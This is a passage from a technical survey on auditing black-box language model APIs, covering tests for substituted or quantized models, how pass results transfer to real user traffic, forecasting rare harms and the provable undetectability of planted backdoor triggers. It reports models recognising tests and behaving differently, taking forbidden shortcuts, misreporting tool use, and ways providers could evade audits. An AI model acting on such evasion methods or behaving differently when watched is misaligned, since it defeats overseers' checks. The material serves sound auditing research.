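With 250 queries and a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the test detected watermarks (hidden statistical patterns added to the text) and lower numerical precision with a median probability of 77.4%. Its success varied greatly between models. For Llama-3 8B, it detected 4-bit weights 93% of the time and 8-bit weights 79%, but for the similar Llama-3.1 8B, it detected 8-bit weights only 8% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. It detected 42 steps of extra training more than half the time, even when that training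 used computer code and the test used Wikipedia passages. It always detected a swap for a different model, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters of swaps in the examples Gao and colleagues report.

### Scoring answers with the reference's probabilities

An auditor who has the reference's weights can calculate how likely the reference would be to write each answer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (ICLR 2026) does this with 100 ordinary user prompts. For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the black box and generates 100 with the reference. The auditor scores each answer by how far down the reference's list of likely next tokens its tokens appear, then ranks the black box's score among the reference's 100 scores.

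If the two models are equal, every rank is equally likely. The ranks from 100 prompts should therefore be spread evenly, and a standard statistical test checks whether they are.

This test cannot detect a change that only moves probability between answers with the same score. It also pools the ranks from all prompts, so opposite changes can cancel out. If the black box's answers always rank in the lower half for half of the prompts and in the upper half for the rest, the combined ranks can still be evenly distributed.

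*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* averages the detection rate over every share of queries a provider might divert, from none to all. This average was between 39% and 64% for three models with 4-bit weights, and between 5% and 13% for 8-bit weights. Flagging 5% of boxes at random would score 5%. The test was much better at detecting hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety training, with averages between 86% and 90%.

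A substitute model is harder to detect when it handles only part of the traffic. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) treats such a service as a mixture of two models. If 10% of answers come from the substitute, the total variation distance ε from the reference is a tenth of what full substitution would give. If the number of answers a test requires grows as 1/ε², it then requires 100 times as many.

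*API-TAIL* looks for individual answers that the reference would have been very unlikely to produce. For each of 200 answers, the auditor adds up how unlikely each token is under the reference, subtracts the expected total and divides by the standard deviation. The provider may have used a different temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores are centred on zero, then counts how many answers still score above 3. A change of settings alone tends to shift all the scores together, but a substitute model can leave a few extreme scores.

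When 10% of answers came from a substitute model, the method detected it with a probability of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. It flagged honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. It did worst when the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the release before the advertised Qwen3.8-27B. When the substitute's answers came from its developer's own platform and were up to 400 tokens long, the method detected it at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the traffic went to the older model.

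The method counts only surprising answers, so it cannot detect a black box that is too predictable. A provider that stored one typical answer to each prompt and always returned it would probably pass, because the auditor sends each prompt only once.

### Asking for a single word

Limiting answers to one word leaves few enough possible outcomes for general tests to be practical. Bruckner asked 165 models for things like a random number, a colour or a coin flip, using ten tasks in each of four languages. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own pattern of preferred answers. When asked 30 times for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while GPT-4o mostly returned 42, 37 or 57.

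The auditor compares the two models' answers to each question using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones. If the average over all questions is below a threshold, the auditor accepts the provider's claim. Bruckner tested this by splitting each model's answers into two halves, then comparing each half with the other and with halves from other models. With all 40 questions and a threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the method rejects 7.3% of true claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones. With eight questions, or about 120 queries, both error rates are 10.6%.

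These trials compared each model with all 164 others, most of them unrelated, so the error rates are probably higher when the other model is a smaller one from the same family. The trials also did not measure how well the method detects lower precision. The test cannot detect a change that doesn't affect which numbers, colours and cities a model picks most often, even if the change alters longer answers.

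Other short-answer tests use questions chosen to separate particular models. Fang and colleagues look for questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, preferably ones that the reference answers consistently and a cheaper model answers differently. Their test detected all 155 substitutions they tried and rejected none of the 16 controls without a substitution. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests each question separately and then combines the results, because only a few questions may reveal a difference.

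### Sharing the random seed

Karvonen and colleagues remove most of the randomness instead of measuring it. Common software chooses a token by computing a score for every token in the vocabulary, adding random noise to each score and picking the token with the highest total. A random number generator produces the noise from a starting number called the seed. If the provider accepts the auditor's seed, the auditor can add the same noise to the reference's scores and work out which token should have come next.

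When a token differed, the test measured how far its total fell below the highest total. Rounding errors usually leave a small gap, while a wrong model produces larger ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, which can be a single long answer.

Seed matching also tests a stricter claim than the other methods do. If a provider uses the right model with a different seed, its answers follow exactly the right distribution, but the auditor will find many mismatches.

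Without the seed, an auditor could check how unlikely the answers are, on average, under the reference. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider could defeat this check by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average matched the reference's. Detection fell almost to chance, but the seed-matched test still detected the model.

The method requires the model's weights, a provider that accepts seeds, and knowledge of how the provider's software turns seeds into noise. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the tester doesn't need a seed. But the result covers only requests at temperature zero, and a provider could treat those differently from other requests.

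| Test | Access to the reference | Queries per verdict | Changes tried | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Sample answers | 250 | Lower precision, watermarks, extra training, other models | Median 77% for precision and watermarks | 4–7% |
| *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* | Weights | 100 | Lower precision, hidden instructions, extra training, other models | 39–64% for 4-bit weights, averaged over shares diverted | 6–9% |
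| Bruckner | Sample answers | About 120 | Other models | 89% | 11% |
| *API-TAIL* | Weights | 200 | Other models for 5–25% of answers | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, at 10% diverted | At most 6.9% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Weights, seed and sampling method | About 300 tokens | Lower precision, wrong temperature or seed, sampling bugs | Nearly 100% for 4-bit weights | 1% |

The detection rates are not directly comparable, because each test faced different changes.

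### Which differences count as honest

Every test needs a *null hypothesis*, a description of how an honest provider behaves. The simplest is that the black box's answers have exactly the same distribution as those of the auditor's copy of the reference, but few honest providers would meet it. Providers round differently, choose their own default temperatures, discourage repeated words and add their own instructions to each prompt. In models that send each token through only part of the network, the part used can also depend on which other customers' requests the server is processing.

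Small formatting differences can also distort a test's results. One provider of a Mistral model left out the space at the start of each answer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* reports that this shifted every character by one position, and the position-by-position test flagged the provider every time. Restoring the space cut the flag rate to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%.

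Gao and colleagues count a provider as honest if it runs the reference at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. They test the provider against each version and flag it only if both tests reject. If the provider runs one of the two, the test against that version rejects no more often than its stated false-alarm rate, so the combined test doesn't either. But the combined test may detect fewer real changes.

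*API-TAIL* allows 16 to 19 honest configurations and sets its threshold high enough for all of them. In one setting, leaving out the configurations that discourage repeated words raised the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own service to 27%. With the same allowances, versions of the rank test and the position-by-position test never detected a 10% substitution. The company that developed *API-TAIL* adapted both rival tests for this comparison, so their original designs may do better. When it checked one model with a sampling plan closer to that of Gao and colleagues, the position-by-position test still detected nothing.

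Karvonen and colleagues define honest behaviour by running the reference on several kinds of hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the differences between hardware made a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 undetectable. When the auditor and the provider used the same hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

The most contested case is a provider that runs the right model but adds its own hidden instructions to each prompt. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) audits models by asking them to choose between equivalent software tools, such as different calendar programs. This test flagged such providers 7% of the time, compared with 67% for the position-by-position test and 53% for the rank test.

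Wang and colleagues call these false alarms, which is right if the provider promised only to use a particular set of weights. But added instructions can change every answer a customer receives, and they can include the safety-disabling instructions that the rank test detects well. A customer who expects the model to answer as the reference does would want to know about any added instructions. Before choosing a null hypothesis, the auditor must therefore decide whether the provider promised the same weights or the same behaviour.

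### What audits of commercial services found

In a 2024 audit by Gao and colleagues, 11 of 31 endpoints (35%) failed. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because each test had a false-alarm rate of 1% and an endpoint failed only if the test rejected it in at least half of ten repetitions. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. On Wikipedia passages, its version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

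Auditing one endpoint cost less than a dollar per set of prompts. Prompts about code and general instructions revealed more deviations than Wikipedia passages did. One of the paper's three authors co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and reports that no provider saw the results before publication.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied *shadow APIs*, services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they send requests. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with a tool that identifies models from their answers to specially written questions. Eleven (45.8%) failed, and another three differed substantially from the official models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 84% through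 Google's own service and about 37% through the three resellers.

Zhang and colleagues caution that even a match with a specific other model is evidence of substitution, not proof, and does not show what the operator intended. They chose the three services partly for their popularity, so 45.8% is not an estimate for the whole market.

Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In ten pairs, the two providers' answers differed more than the answers from some pairs of different models did. Possible innocent explanations include updated weights and openly disclosed changes in precision.

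Honest mistakes can be serious too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks in 2025. It prevented the system from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

### What a pass means

A pass on one of these tests gives no upper limit on the distance between the two models, whereas a run of matching answers from a deterministic black box does. A pass means only that, for these prompts and this number of answers, the chosen statistic did not differ by more than the test allows. For example, the "yes no" black box could pass the position-by-position test at a distance of 1, the largest possible.

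A pass can still be good evidence against a particular change if the auditor knows how often the test detects it. Suppose half of all providers secretly use 8-bit weights and the others are honest. With the test of Gao and colleagues, a provider of Llama-3 8B that passes has about an 18% chance of secretly using them. For Llama-3.1 8B, the chance is 49%, so a pass is almost no evidence. Together AI passed every test in the 2024 audit even though it had said that it used lower precision. It was one of two providers that disclosed changes that could affect their answers.

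## What does a pass say about the inputs that users send?

A pass limits the mismatch rate among users only if the test distribution gives enough weight to the inputs they send. Whether the weight is enough depends on the largest factor by which any input is more common among users than in the test.

### The transfer rule

Let D(x) be the probability of input x under the test distribution and U(x) its probability under the user distribution. Suppose no input is more than ρ times as likely among users as in the test, so U(x) ≤ ρD(x) for every x. The users' mismatch rate is the total probability, under U, of the deviation set S. Therefore

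users' mismatch rate = Σ U(x) ≤ ρ Σ D(x) = ρ × tested mismatch rate,

where both sums run over the inputs in S.

In the eight-input example, suppose the auditor draws all eight inputs equally often, but users send 111 half the time and the other seven equally often. Input 111 is then four times as likely among users as in the test, so ρ is 4. The toy box's mismatch rate is also four times as high among users, at 50% compared with 12.5% in the test. A smaller multiple would not be safe, because the auditor doesn't know which inputs are in the deviation set and has to allow for the worst one.

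If the test never produces 111, no value of ρ meets the condition, and the rule gives no limit at all.

Any fixed list of prompts has this problem. An auditor who always sends the same 25 Wikipedia passages gives every other prompt a probability of zero, so the rule guarantees nothing for people who send other prompts. The auditor may still have good reason to think that a cheap substitute would answer almost any prompt differently, but that is a judgement about which substitutions are likely, and the test doesn't support it.

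A weaker version of the rule allows exceptions. If the ratio stays below ρ except on inputs that make up a share β of user requests, the users' mismatch rate is at most ρ times the tested rate, plus β. With a tested rate of at most 0.03%, ρ = 10 and exceptions covering 1% of requests, the limit is 1.3%. The exceptions contribute 1 percentage point of that, which more queries from the same test distribution would not reduce.

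When answers are random, the same rule holds for the average total variation distance. But the practical tests for language models give no upper limit on that distance, so there is no limit to multiply by ρ.

### The limit at the scale of a large service

Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 queries to a service that answers 100 million requests a day, and every answer matches the reference function. This limits the mismatch rate on the test distribution to about 0.03% at 95% confidence. If users' requests follow that distribution exactly, the pass is consistent with up to about 30,000 deviating answers a day. If some inputs are 100 times as common among users as in the test distribution, it is consistent with up to 3 million.

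| Largest ratio ρ | Limit on the users' mismatch rate | Deviating answers a day, at most | Matching queries needed to limit them to 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3 million | 1 million |
| 3,340 | 100% | 100 million | 33 million |

These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. At ratios of about 3,340 or more, the pass doesn't rule out even a service that deviates on every request.

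Ratios that large can easily arise. If tax software sends one in a million requests during the audit and one in a hundred before the filing deadline, its requests have become 10,000 times as common.

Even with a ratio of 1, showing that the service gives at most one deviating answer a day on average would take about 300 million matching queries, three times its daily traffic.

### Why real requests are worth more than free choice

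An auditor rarely knows ρ, because nobody can write down the probability of every prompt that people might send. If the auditor tests on a random sample of real requests, the test distribution is the user distribution, so ρ is 1 and the auditor doesn't need to know the probabilities.

Theorists call this setting *distribution-free testing*. According to Balcan and colleagues, Halevy and Kushilevitz introduced it for testers who do not know the distribution that defines the distance. The basic equality test works in this setting because its proof uses only independent draws. The auditor can run it on randomly chosen user requests, whatever they are about.

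Being able to choose queries freely helps much less here, because against an arbitrary deviation set it can reduce the number of queries by only a constant factor. If an auditor's own prompts have a ratio of 100, switching to real requests reduces the number needed for the same guarantee by a factor of 100.

Being able to choose the inputs matters much more when the auditor tests for a whole class of functions. For linear functions, for example, the number of random inputs needed grows with n, the number of input bits.

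Alon, Hod and Weinstein (2018) recall in *On Active and Passive Testing* a general upper bound that explains why a single reference function is so much easier to test with random inputs than a large class. Testing whether a function belongs to a class C with random inputs takes at most as many queries as learning a function in C, plus order 1/ε queries to check the result. Learning takes at most order log|C|/ε queries, where |C| is the number of functions in C. If C contains only the reference g, log|C| is zero and only the order 1/ε queries for the check remain.

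Including some real requests in the test also guarantees an upper limit on ρ. If each test query has a one-in-ten chance of being a randomly chosen real request, every input is at least a tenth as likely in the test as among users, so ρ is at most 10 whatever the other queries are. If 10,000 queries all match, the users' mismatch rate is then at most 0.3%. But the roughly 1,000 real requests among them would give about the same limit on their own.

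### Choosing among real requests

Balcan and colleagues introduced *active testing*, a middle ground between letting the tester choose any input and giving it only random ones. The tester collects a large sample of natural inputs and then chooses which ones to query. The restriction comes from machine learning, where invented inputs often make no sense. For instance, medical researchers can examine any patient in a database, but they cannot find out whether that patient would be ill at a different age.

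For linear functions, Alon and colleagues found that this choice saves only a logarithmic factor, so a tester still needs about n/log n queries. The saving is larger for some other classes, such as functions on the numbers from 0 to 1 that return 1 on at most d separate intervals. Balcan and colleagues found that an active tester needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ queries for this class, regardless of d and of the distribution.

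An auditor can test a language model on either natural or invented prompts, since the model will answer both. The reason to use natural prompts is that users may never send the invented ones.

*Stratified sampling* is a simple way to choose among real requests. The auditor sorts them into groups, or strata, and decides how many to draw from each. Suppose 1% of the 100 million daily requests concern chemistry. A random sample of 10,000 contains about 100 of these, and if all of them match, the mismatch rate on chemistry could still be 3%, or 30,000 answers a day. If the auditor instead draws 5,000 requests from chemistry and 5,000 from everything else, and all of them match, there could be at most about 600 mismatched chemistry answers a day.

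This division of the queries weakens the overall limit, raising it from 30,000 deviating answers a day to about 60,000. When every answer matches, no division gives a better overall limit than sampling each group in proportion to its traffic. Stratification therefore makes sense when the auditor cares more about some deviations than others, or has reason to expect deviations in a particular group.

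For some other quantities, choosing queries pays off more. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, studied *calibration*, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 90% of the questions it answers with 90% confidence. Let r be the share of questions the model gets wrong, m the number of answers that the auditor can check against the truth, and L a limit on how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy changes as confidence changes. The smallest achievable error in measuring miscalibration is of order

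- (Lr/m)^(1/3) with random questions, up to a logarithmic factor in the proof;
- √(r/m) when the auditor chooses which confidence levels to test.

With m = 10,000 answers, r = 16% and L = 1.4, these come to 2.8 and 0.4 percentage points, ignoring constants. Wang concludes that better models are harder to audit, because a calibration gap as large as r cannot be detected until m reaches about 1/r.

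That threshold resembles the 1/ε queries that the equality test needs, but the two rates apply only to calibration. A mismatch rate is an average of yes-or-no results, so random queries already estimate it with an error of about √(μ/k), where μ is the mismatch rate and k is the number of queries, and the cube-root penalty doesn't affect equality testing.

### How well past requests predict future ones

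Even a perfect sample of real requests describes past use, which may differ from future use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how much this matters at OpenAI. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, they compared the predicted rates with the real ones. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

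Predictions from recent traffic were off by an average factor of 1.75, and predictions from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44. The WildChat result is encouraging for outside auditors, who usually have no access to a provider's logs.

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low and concerned how often the model used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real service. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Overall, the method was no more accurate for GPT-5.4 than assuming its rates would match the previous model's.

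The average error of 1.75 can't be taken as the value of ρ, because the study counted broad categories of misbehaviour across all traffic, while ρ depends on the single input whose frequency differs most. The sample also left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and requests through the programming interface. The transfer rule therefore gives no guarantee to a company that builds its product on that interface, since the test distribution gave no weight to its kind of traffic.

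### Forecasting behaviour rarer than the sample

A random sample of one million conversations has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Some researchers try to predict such failures from milder signs in the sample.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's answers are random. A prompt that never produced dangerous instructions in the test may still do so once in a thousand tries. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p, and forecast its highest values as follows:

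1. Estimate p for each test prompt, from repeated answers or from the model's own token probabilities.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts.

On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the most effective prompt in 100 works once in 9 million tries and the most effective in 1,000 works once in 3,000, so that −ln p halves from 16 to 8. If it keeps halving, the most effective prompt in 10,000 will work once in 55 tries, and the most effective in 100,000 will work once in seven. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have found nothing.

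The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

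The forecast depends on a smooth tail. For many distributions, extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reason to expect the highest scores to follow a straight line, but only far enough into the tail, and the sample may not reach that far. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and user prompts come from the same distribution, so ρ is again 1. They tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude. A service with billions of requests a day would have to extrapolate much further from a sample of a thousand.

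If f and g are deterministic, each input either matches or doesn't, so a clean run also gives an equality auditor no near misses to extrapolate from. A deliberately placed trigger need not lie on any smooth curve either.

Two successors estimate rare events in other ways. One is *RARETRAP*, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). It searches for prompts that make a model consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and estimates how often such behaviour would occur under a reference distribution of prompts. It produced estimates for ten open-weight models and two frontier models. Applying such an estimate to the prompts that users send still requires a limit on ρ.

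*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a single prompt. The method alters the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. It then corrects for the change by weighting each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions. This technique, called *importance sampling*, can estimate probabilities too small to measure by repeatedly sampling the original model, but altering the activations requires white-box access.

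### When the model recognises the test

Test prompts often differ from real requests in ways a model can detect. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use.

This undermines the transfer rule because a prompt that looks like a test and an ordinary request on the same subject are different inputs, and a model may match the reference on the first and deviate on the second. Suppose 99% of an auditor's prompts look like tests to the model and none of the users' requests do. The remaining 1% of the auditor's prompts then have to represent all user traffic, so ρ is at least 100. Of 10,000 matching queries, only about 100 are evidence about the behaviour that users see, and the auditor may not know which ones. At best,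 those 100 limit the mismatch rate to 3%.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the answers. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

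But all six models studied in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. An auditor therefore can't correct for models recognizing tests by assuming that they all behave better when tested.

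Real conversations are again the best available remedy. When Williams and colleagues replayed such conversations with GPT-5.2, the model labelled only 5.1% of the resulting records as tests, about the same share as it labelled in real traffic.

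## Does the guarantee survive when deviations are hidden on rare inputs?

The tester's guarantee survives, because it never covered boxes with a mismatch rate above zero but below ε. Someone can keep a box in this promise gap by making it deviate only on rare enough trigger inputs. But a small mismatch rate doesn't imply little harm, because all the harm can come from those inputs, and people who know the triggers can send them as often as they like.

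### From mismatch rate to harm

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a random sample of applications. This test would expose a model that is often wrong, but not one that misbehaves only on rare applications. A dishonest company could then sell applicants advice on how to alter an application slightly so that the model approves it.

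Suppose the bank also has a trusted reference model, and the two models agree on 10,000 random applications. With 95% confidence, they differ on at most 0.03% of applications, or 30 of the 100,000 that the bank receives in a year. If those 30 are wrongly approved loans, the same mismatch rate puts $600,000 at risk when each loan is $20,000 and $30 million when each is $1 million. If the company tells 1,000 fraudsters about the triggers, even the limit of 30 no longer holds, because the test sample came from applicants who didn't know the triggers.

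Let h(x) be the extra harm done when the box deviates on input x, and H the largest value of h. The average extra harm per request is then

Σ U(x) h(x) ≤ users' mismatch rate × H,

where U(x) is the probability of x among users and the sum runs over the deviation set. Matching queries lower the first factor on the right but give no information about H.

The bank can do better by sampling applications in proportion to the amount requested, as financial auditors sample invoices by value. If the year's applications total $2 billion and 10,000 weighted draws all match, deviations affect at most 0.03% of the money, or $600,000, no matter which applications they occur on. In general, if the auditor draws inputs with probability proportional to U(x)h(x), the mismatch rate in the test is proportional to the average extra harm.

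This works because a loan application includes the amount of money at stake. An auditor can't tell from a prompt how harmful a deviating answer could be, since someone can attach any behaviour to any trigger, including a request for a cake recipe. The auditor would have to assume the maximum harm H for every prompt, so the weighting would have no effect.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how rare a harm can be before a clean test stops being useful evidence. Kaur compares an unsafe model, which gives harmful answers at rate p, with an acceptable one that does so half as often. If p is 1%, 520 harmless answers in a row divide the odds that the model is the unsafe one by about 14. If p is one in 1,000, they divide the odds by only 1.3. Once p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 harmless answers cannot halve the odds. An equality test does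 slightly better because a deterministic box that equals the reference never deviates, but 100,000 matching answers still cannot halve the odds of a faulty box if it deviates on fewer than about 0.7 in 100,000 inputs.

### Estimating risk from a random sample

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) examines how accurately an evaluator can estimate a model's risk in use when the model behaves badly only on certain inputs. Risk is the average loss per answer, with each loss between 0 and 1. The evaluator has to distinguish a safe model, which serves as the reference g, from an unsafe one that gives the same answers outside the deviation set.

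One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow. The numbers here are made up for illustration, and δ no longer stands for an error probability.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of test queries | 10,000 test drives |
| ε | Share of test inputs in the deviation set | 1 snowy drive in 100,000 |
| δ | Share of user inputs in the deviation set | Half of all drives |
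| L | Difference in average loss between deviating and other inputs | 0.2 |

The first result concerns a passive evaluator, who draws inputs at random from the test distribution. Whatever method this evaluator uses, for at least one of the two models the average error of the estimate is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The last factor is the chance that all m queries miss the deviation set, about 90% in the example. When they do, both models give the same answers, so the evaluator has to report the same estimate for both. But their true risks differ by δL, which is 0.1 here, so the estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. The formula gives an error of at least 0.023.

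Srivastava's bound could be twice as large. For any single estimate, the errors for the two models add up to at least δL, so their average is at least δL/2. Srivastava's proof loses a factor of two by first turning the estimate into a yes-or-no decision.

The bound is large in this example because snow is 50,000 times as common among users as in the tests. In the transfer rule, the ratio ρ is at least δ/ε. If the evaluator tests on a random sample of real drives, δ equals ε and the bound becomes (εL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. With 10,000 queries, this is at most about nine millionths of L for any ε. The passive bound therefore does not rule out measuring average risk accurately on real requests.

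### When the evaluator chooses the queries

An evaluator who suspects that snow is a problem can test the car in snow. To rule out such an advantage, Srivastava's second result makes the trigger set random. Each input is a trigger with probability ε, and the evaluator doesn't know which ones are. By the hitting argument used earlier for the basic test, m queries find a trigger with probability at most mε, however the evaluator chooses them. Srivastava concludes that the average error in the worst case is at least

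(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound contains ε where the passive bound has δ because a user's input is no more likely than the evaluator's to land in the random set. Whatever inputs users send, on average a share ε of them are triggers, so the risks of the safe and unsafe models differ by εL on average. With the table's numbers, the bound is less than one in two million, about 50,000 times smaller than the passive one. An evaluator who always reported the safe model's risk would be off by only εL on average, or two in a million.

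Such a small error matters only if the worst outcome is extremely bad. Srivastava caps losses at 1, but if a loss of 1 represents a disaster costing $100 billion, an error of two in a million amounts to $200,000 per request.

The proof wrongly assumes that the average share of triggers among user inputs is still ε after no query has hit a trigger. The evaluator then knows that the queried inputs are not triggers, so if they make up a share w of user requests, the average falls to ε(1 − w). If all users send the same input, for example, a single query of that input reveals the risk exactly, but the theorem implies an error above zero.

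Correcting this is easy. When no query hits, the evaluator has to give the same estimate for the safe model as for the unsafe ones, whose average risk is now higher by ε(1 − w)L. The error is therefore at least

(εL/2)(1 − w)(1 − mε),

which is at least as large as Srivastava's bound if the queried inputs make up no more than half of user requests. A few thousand prompts are nowhere near half of what people ask a chatbot, so the theorem holds in the cases that matter for language models. The corrected proof also needs any m + 1 inputs to be triggers independently of one another, where Srivastava requires this only of any m.

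An extension to triggers that only partly change the answers has a more serious problem. Its formula for the adaptive case gives zero when triggers change the answers completely, which is the case the original theorem covers. The extension is also unnecessary. Partial changes can only be harder to notice than complete ones, so the original bounds, with the correction above, already apply.

Triggers can be much more common among users than in the test if the people sending them know which inputs are triggers. Srivastava argues that this requires the evaluator's computing power to be limited, but it does not. Suppose someone has the list of random triggers and sends only those inputs. Then δ is 1, but the evaluator's chance of finding a trigger is still at most mε. By the same reasoning, the error is at least (L/2)(1 − mε), even for an evaluator with unlimited computing power. With 10,000 queries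 and one trigger in 100,000 inputs, this lower bound is 45% of L.

### A condition the evaluator cannot compute

Srivastava's third result replaces the random list with a secret rule. An input has two parts, and it is a trigger if a *trapdoor one-way function* turns the second part into the first. Such a function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret. Someone who has the secret can turn every request into a trigger, so δ is 1. If each part has n bits, a random input is a trigger with probability 2^(−n), which is about 3 in 10³⁹ for n = 128.

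Srivastava concludes that no evaluator with realistic computing time can distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one noticeably better than by guessing. This result depends on the evaluator being unable to compute the function even in the easy direction. An evaluator who could do so would pick any second part, compute the matching first part, and have a trigger to test with a single query. Srivastava acknowledges that the result therefore fails if the trigger check uses a service that anyone can call.

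The function must therefore be secret as well as hard to reverse. These two properties are not quite enough for the proof, which covers three ways of finding a trigger and rests on the assumption that there are no others. Some functions that are hard to reverse have a few outputs that anyone can predict. For example, the function used in RSA encryption turns 1 into 1 whatever the key. An evaluator who guessed that the rule used RSA could find a trigger by trying an input with 1 in both parts.

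### Looking inside the model

For an evaluator with white-box access, Srivastava gives a positive result. The evaluator has a *probe*, a program that reads the model's internal computation and guesses whether the input is a trigger. The quality of the probe is

γ = (share of triggers it flags) + (share of other inputs it leaves unflagged) − 1,

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses. To estimate the risk in use to within ε_R, with a chance η of failing, Srivastava calls for

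18 ln(12/η) / (γ²ε_R²)

inputs from real use and as many from the test distribution. Without the constants, this is about 1/(γ²ε_R²). If a probe flags 85% of triggers and leaves 95% of other inputs unflagged, γ is 0.8. Estimating the risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence then takes about 1.5 million inputs of each kind.

The trigger rate ε does not appear in this formula because the proof counts every test input as helping the evaluator measure how harmful the model is on triggers. If one test input in 100,000 is a trigger, 1.5 million test inputs contain about 15 triggers, and the probe wrongly flags some 75,000 other inputs. The formula therefore does not show that the probe overcomes the problem of rare triggers.

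The formula also assumes a random sample of real requests. An evaluator who has such a sample and can score the answers doesn't need a probe, because averaging the losses on about 18,400 requests gives the same accuracy.

The rate 1/(γ²ε_R²) does hold for a narrower task, estimating the share of user requests that are triggers. With the probe above, about 29,000 requests are enough to estimate that share to within one percentage point. The estimate could be useful when harm is hard to recognise in the answers, but it is less useful when triggers are also rare among user requests, because false alarms then far outnumber real triggers. The next section describes a benchmark of such probes on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

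### Triggers that no efficient auditor finds

The gap in Srivastava's third proof gives auditors little reassurance. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, triggers can exist that no efficient auditor can find through queries alone, even if the auditor can also query the original model.

An auditor is efficient here if its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which covers anything an auditor could do in practice. Unless its assumptions are false, the theorem rules out a general, efficient method that would find every trigger through queries. It does not show that any model now in use contains such triggers.

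Standard cryptographic assumptions can turn out to be false. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though these don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. An auditor would need every suitable form of cryptography to fail, because one that works is enough to hide a trigger.

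This theorem is consistent with the tester's guarantee. If an efficient auditor practically never finds a deviation, the mismatch rate must be tiny under every test distribution that such an auditor could sample from, so a pass correctly indicates that the rate is small. An auditor who cannot find a trigger in advance may still catch or disable it when it is used, as a later section discusses.

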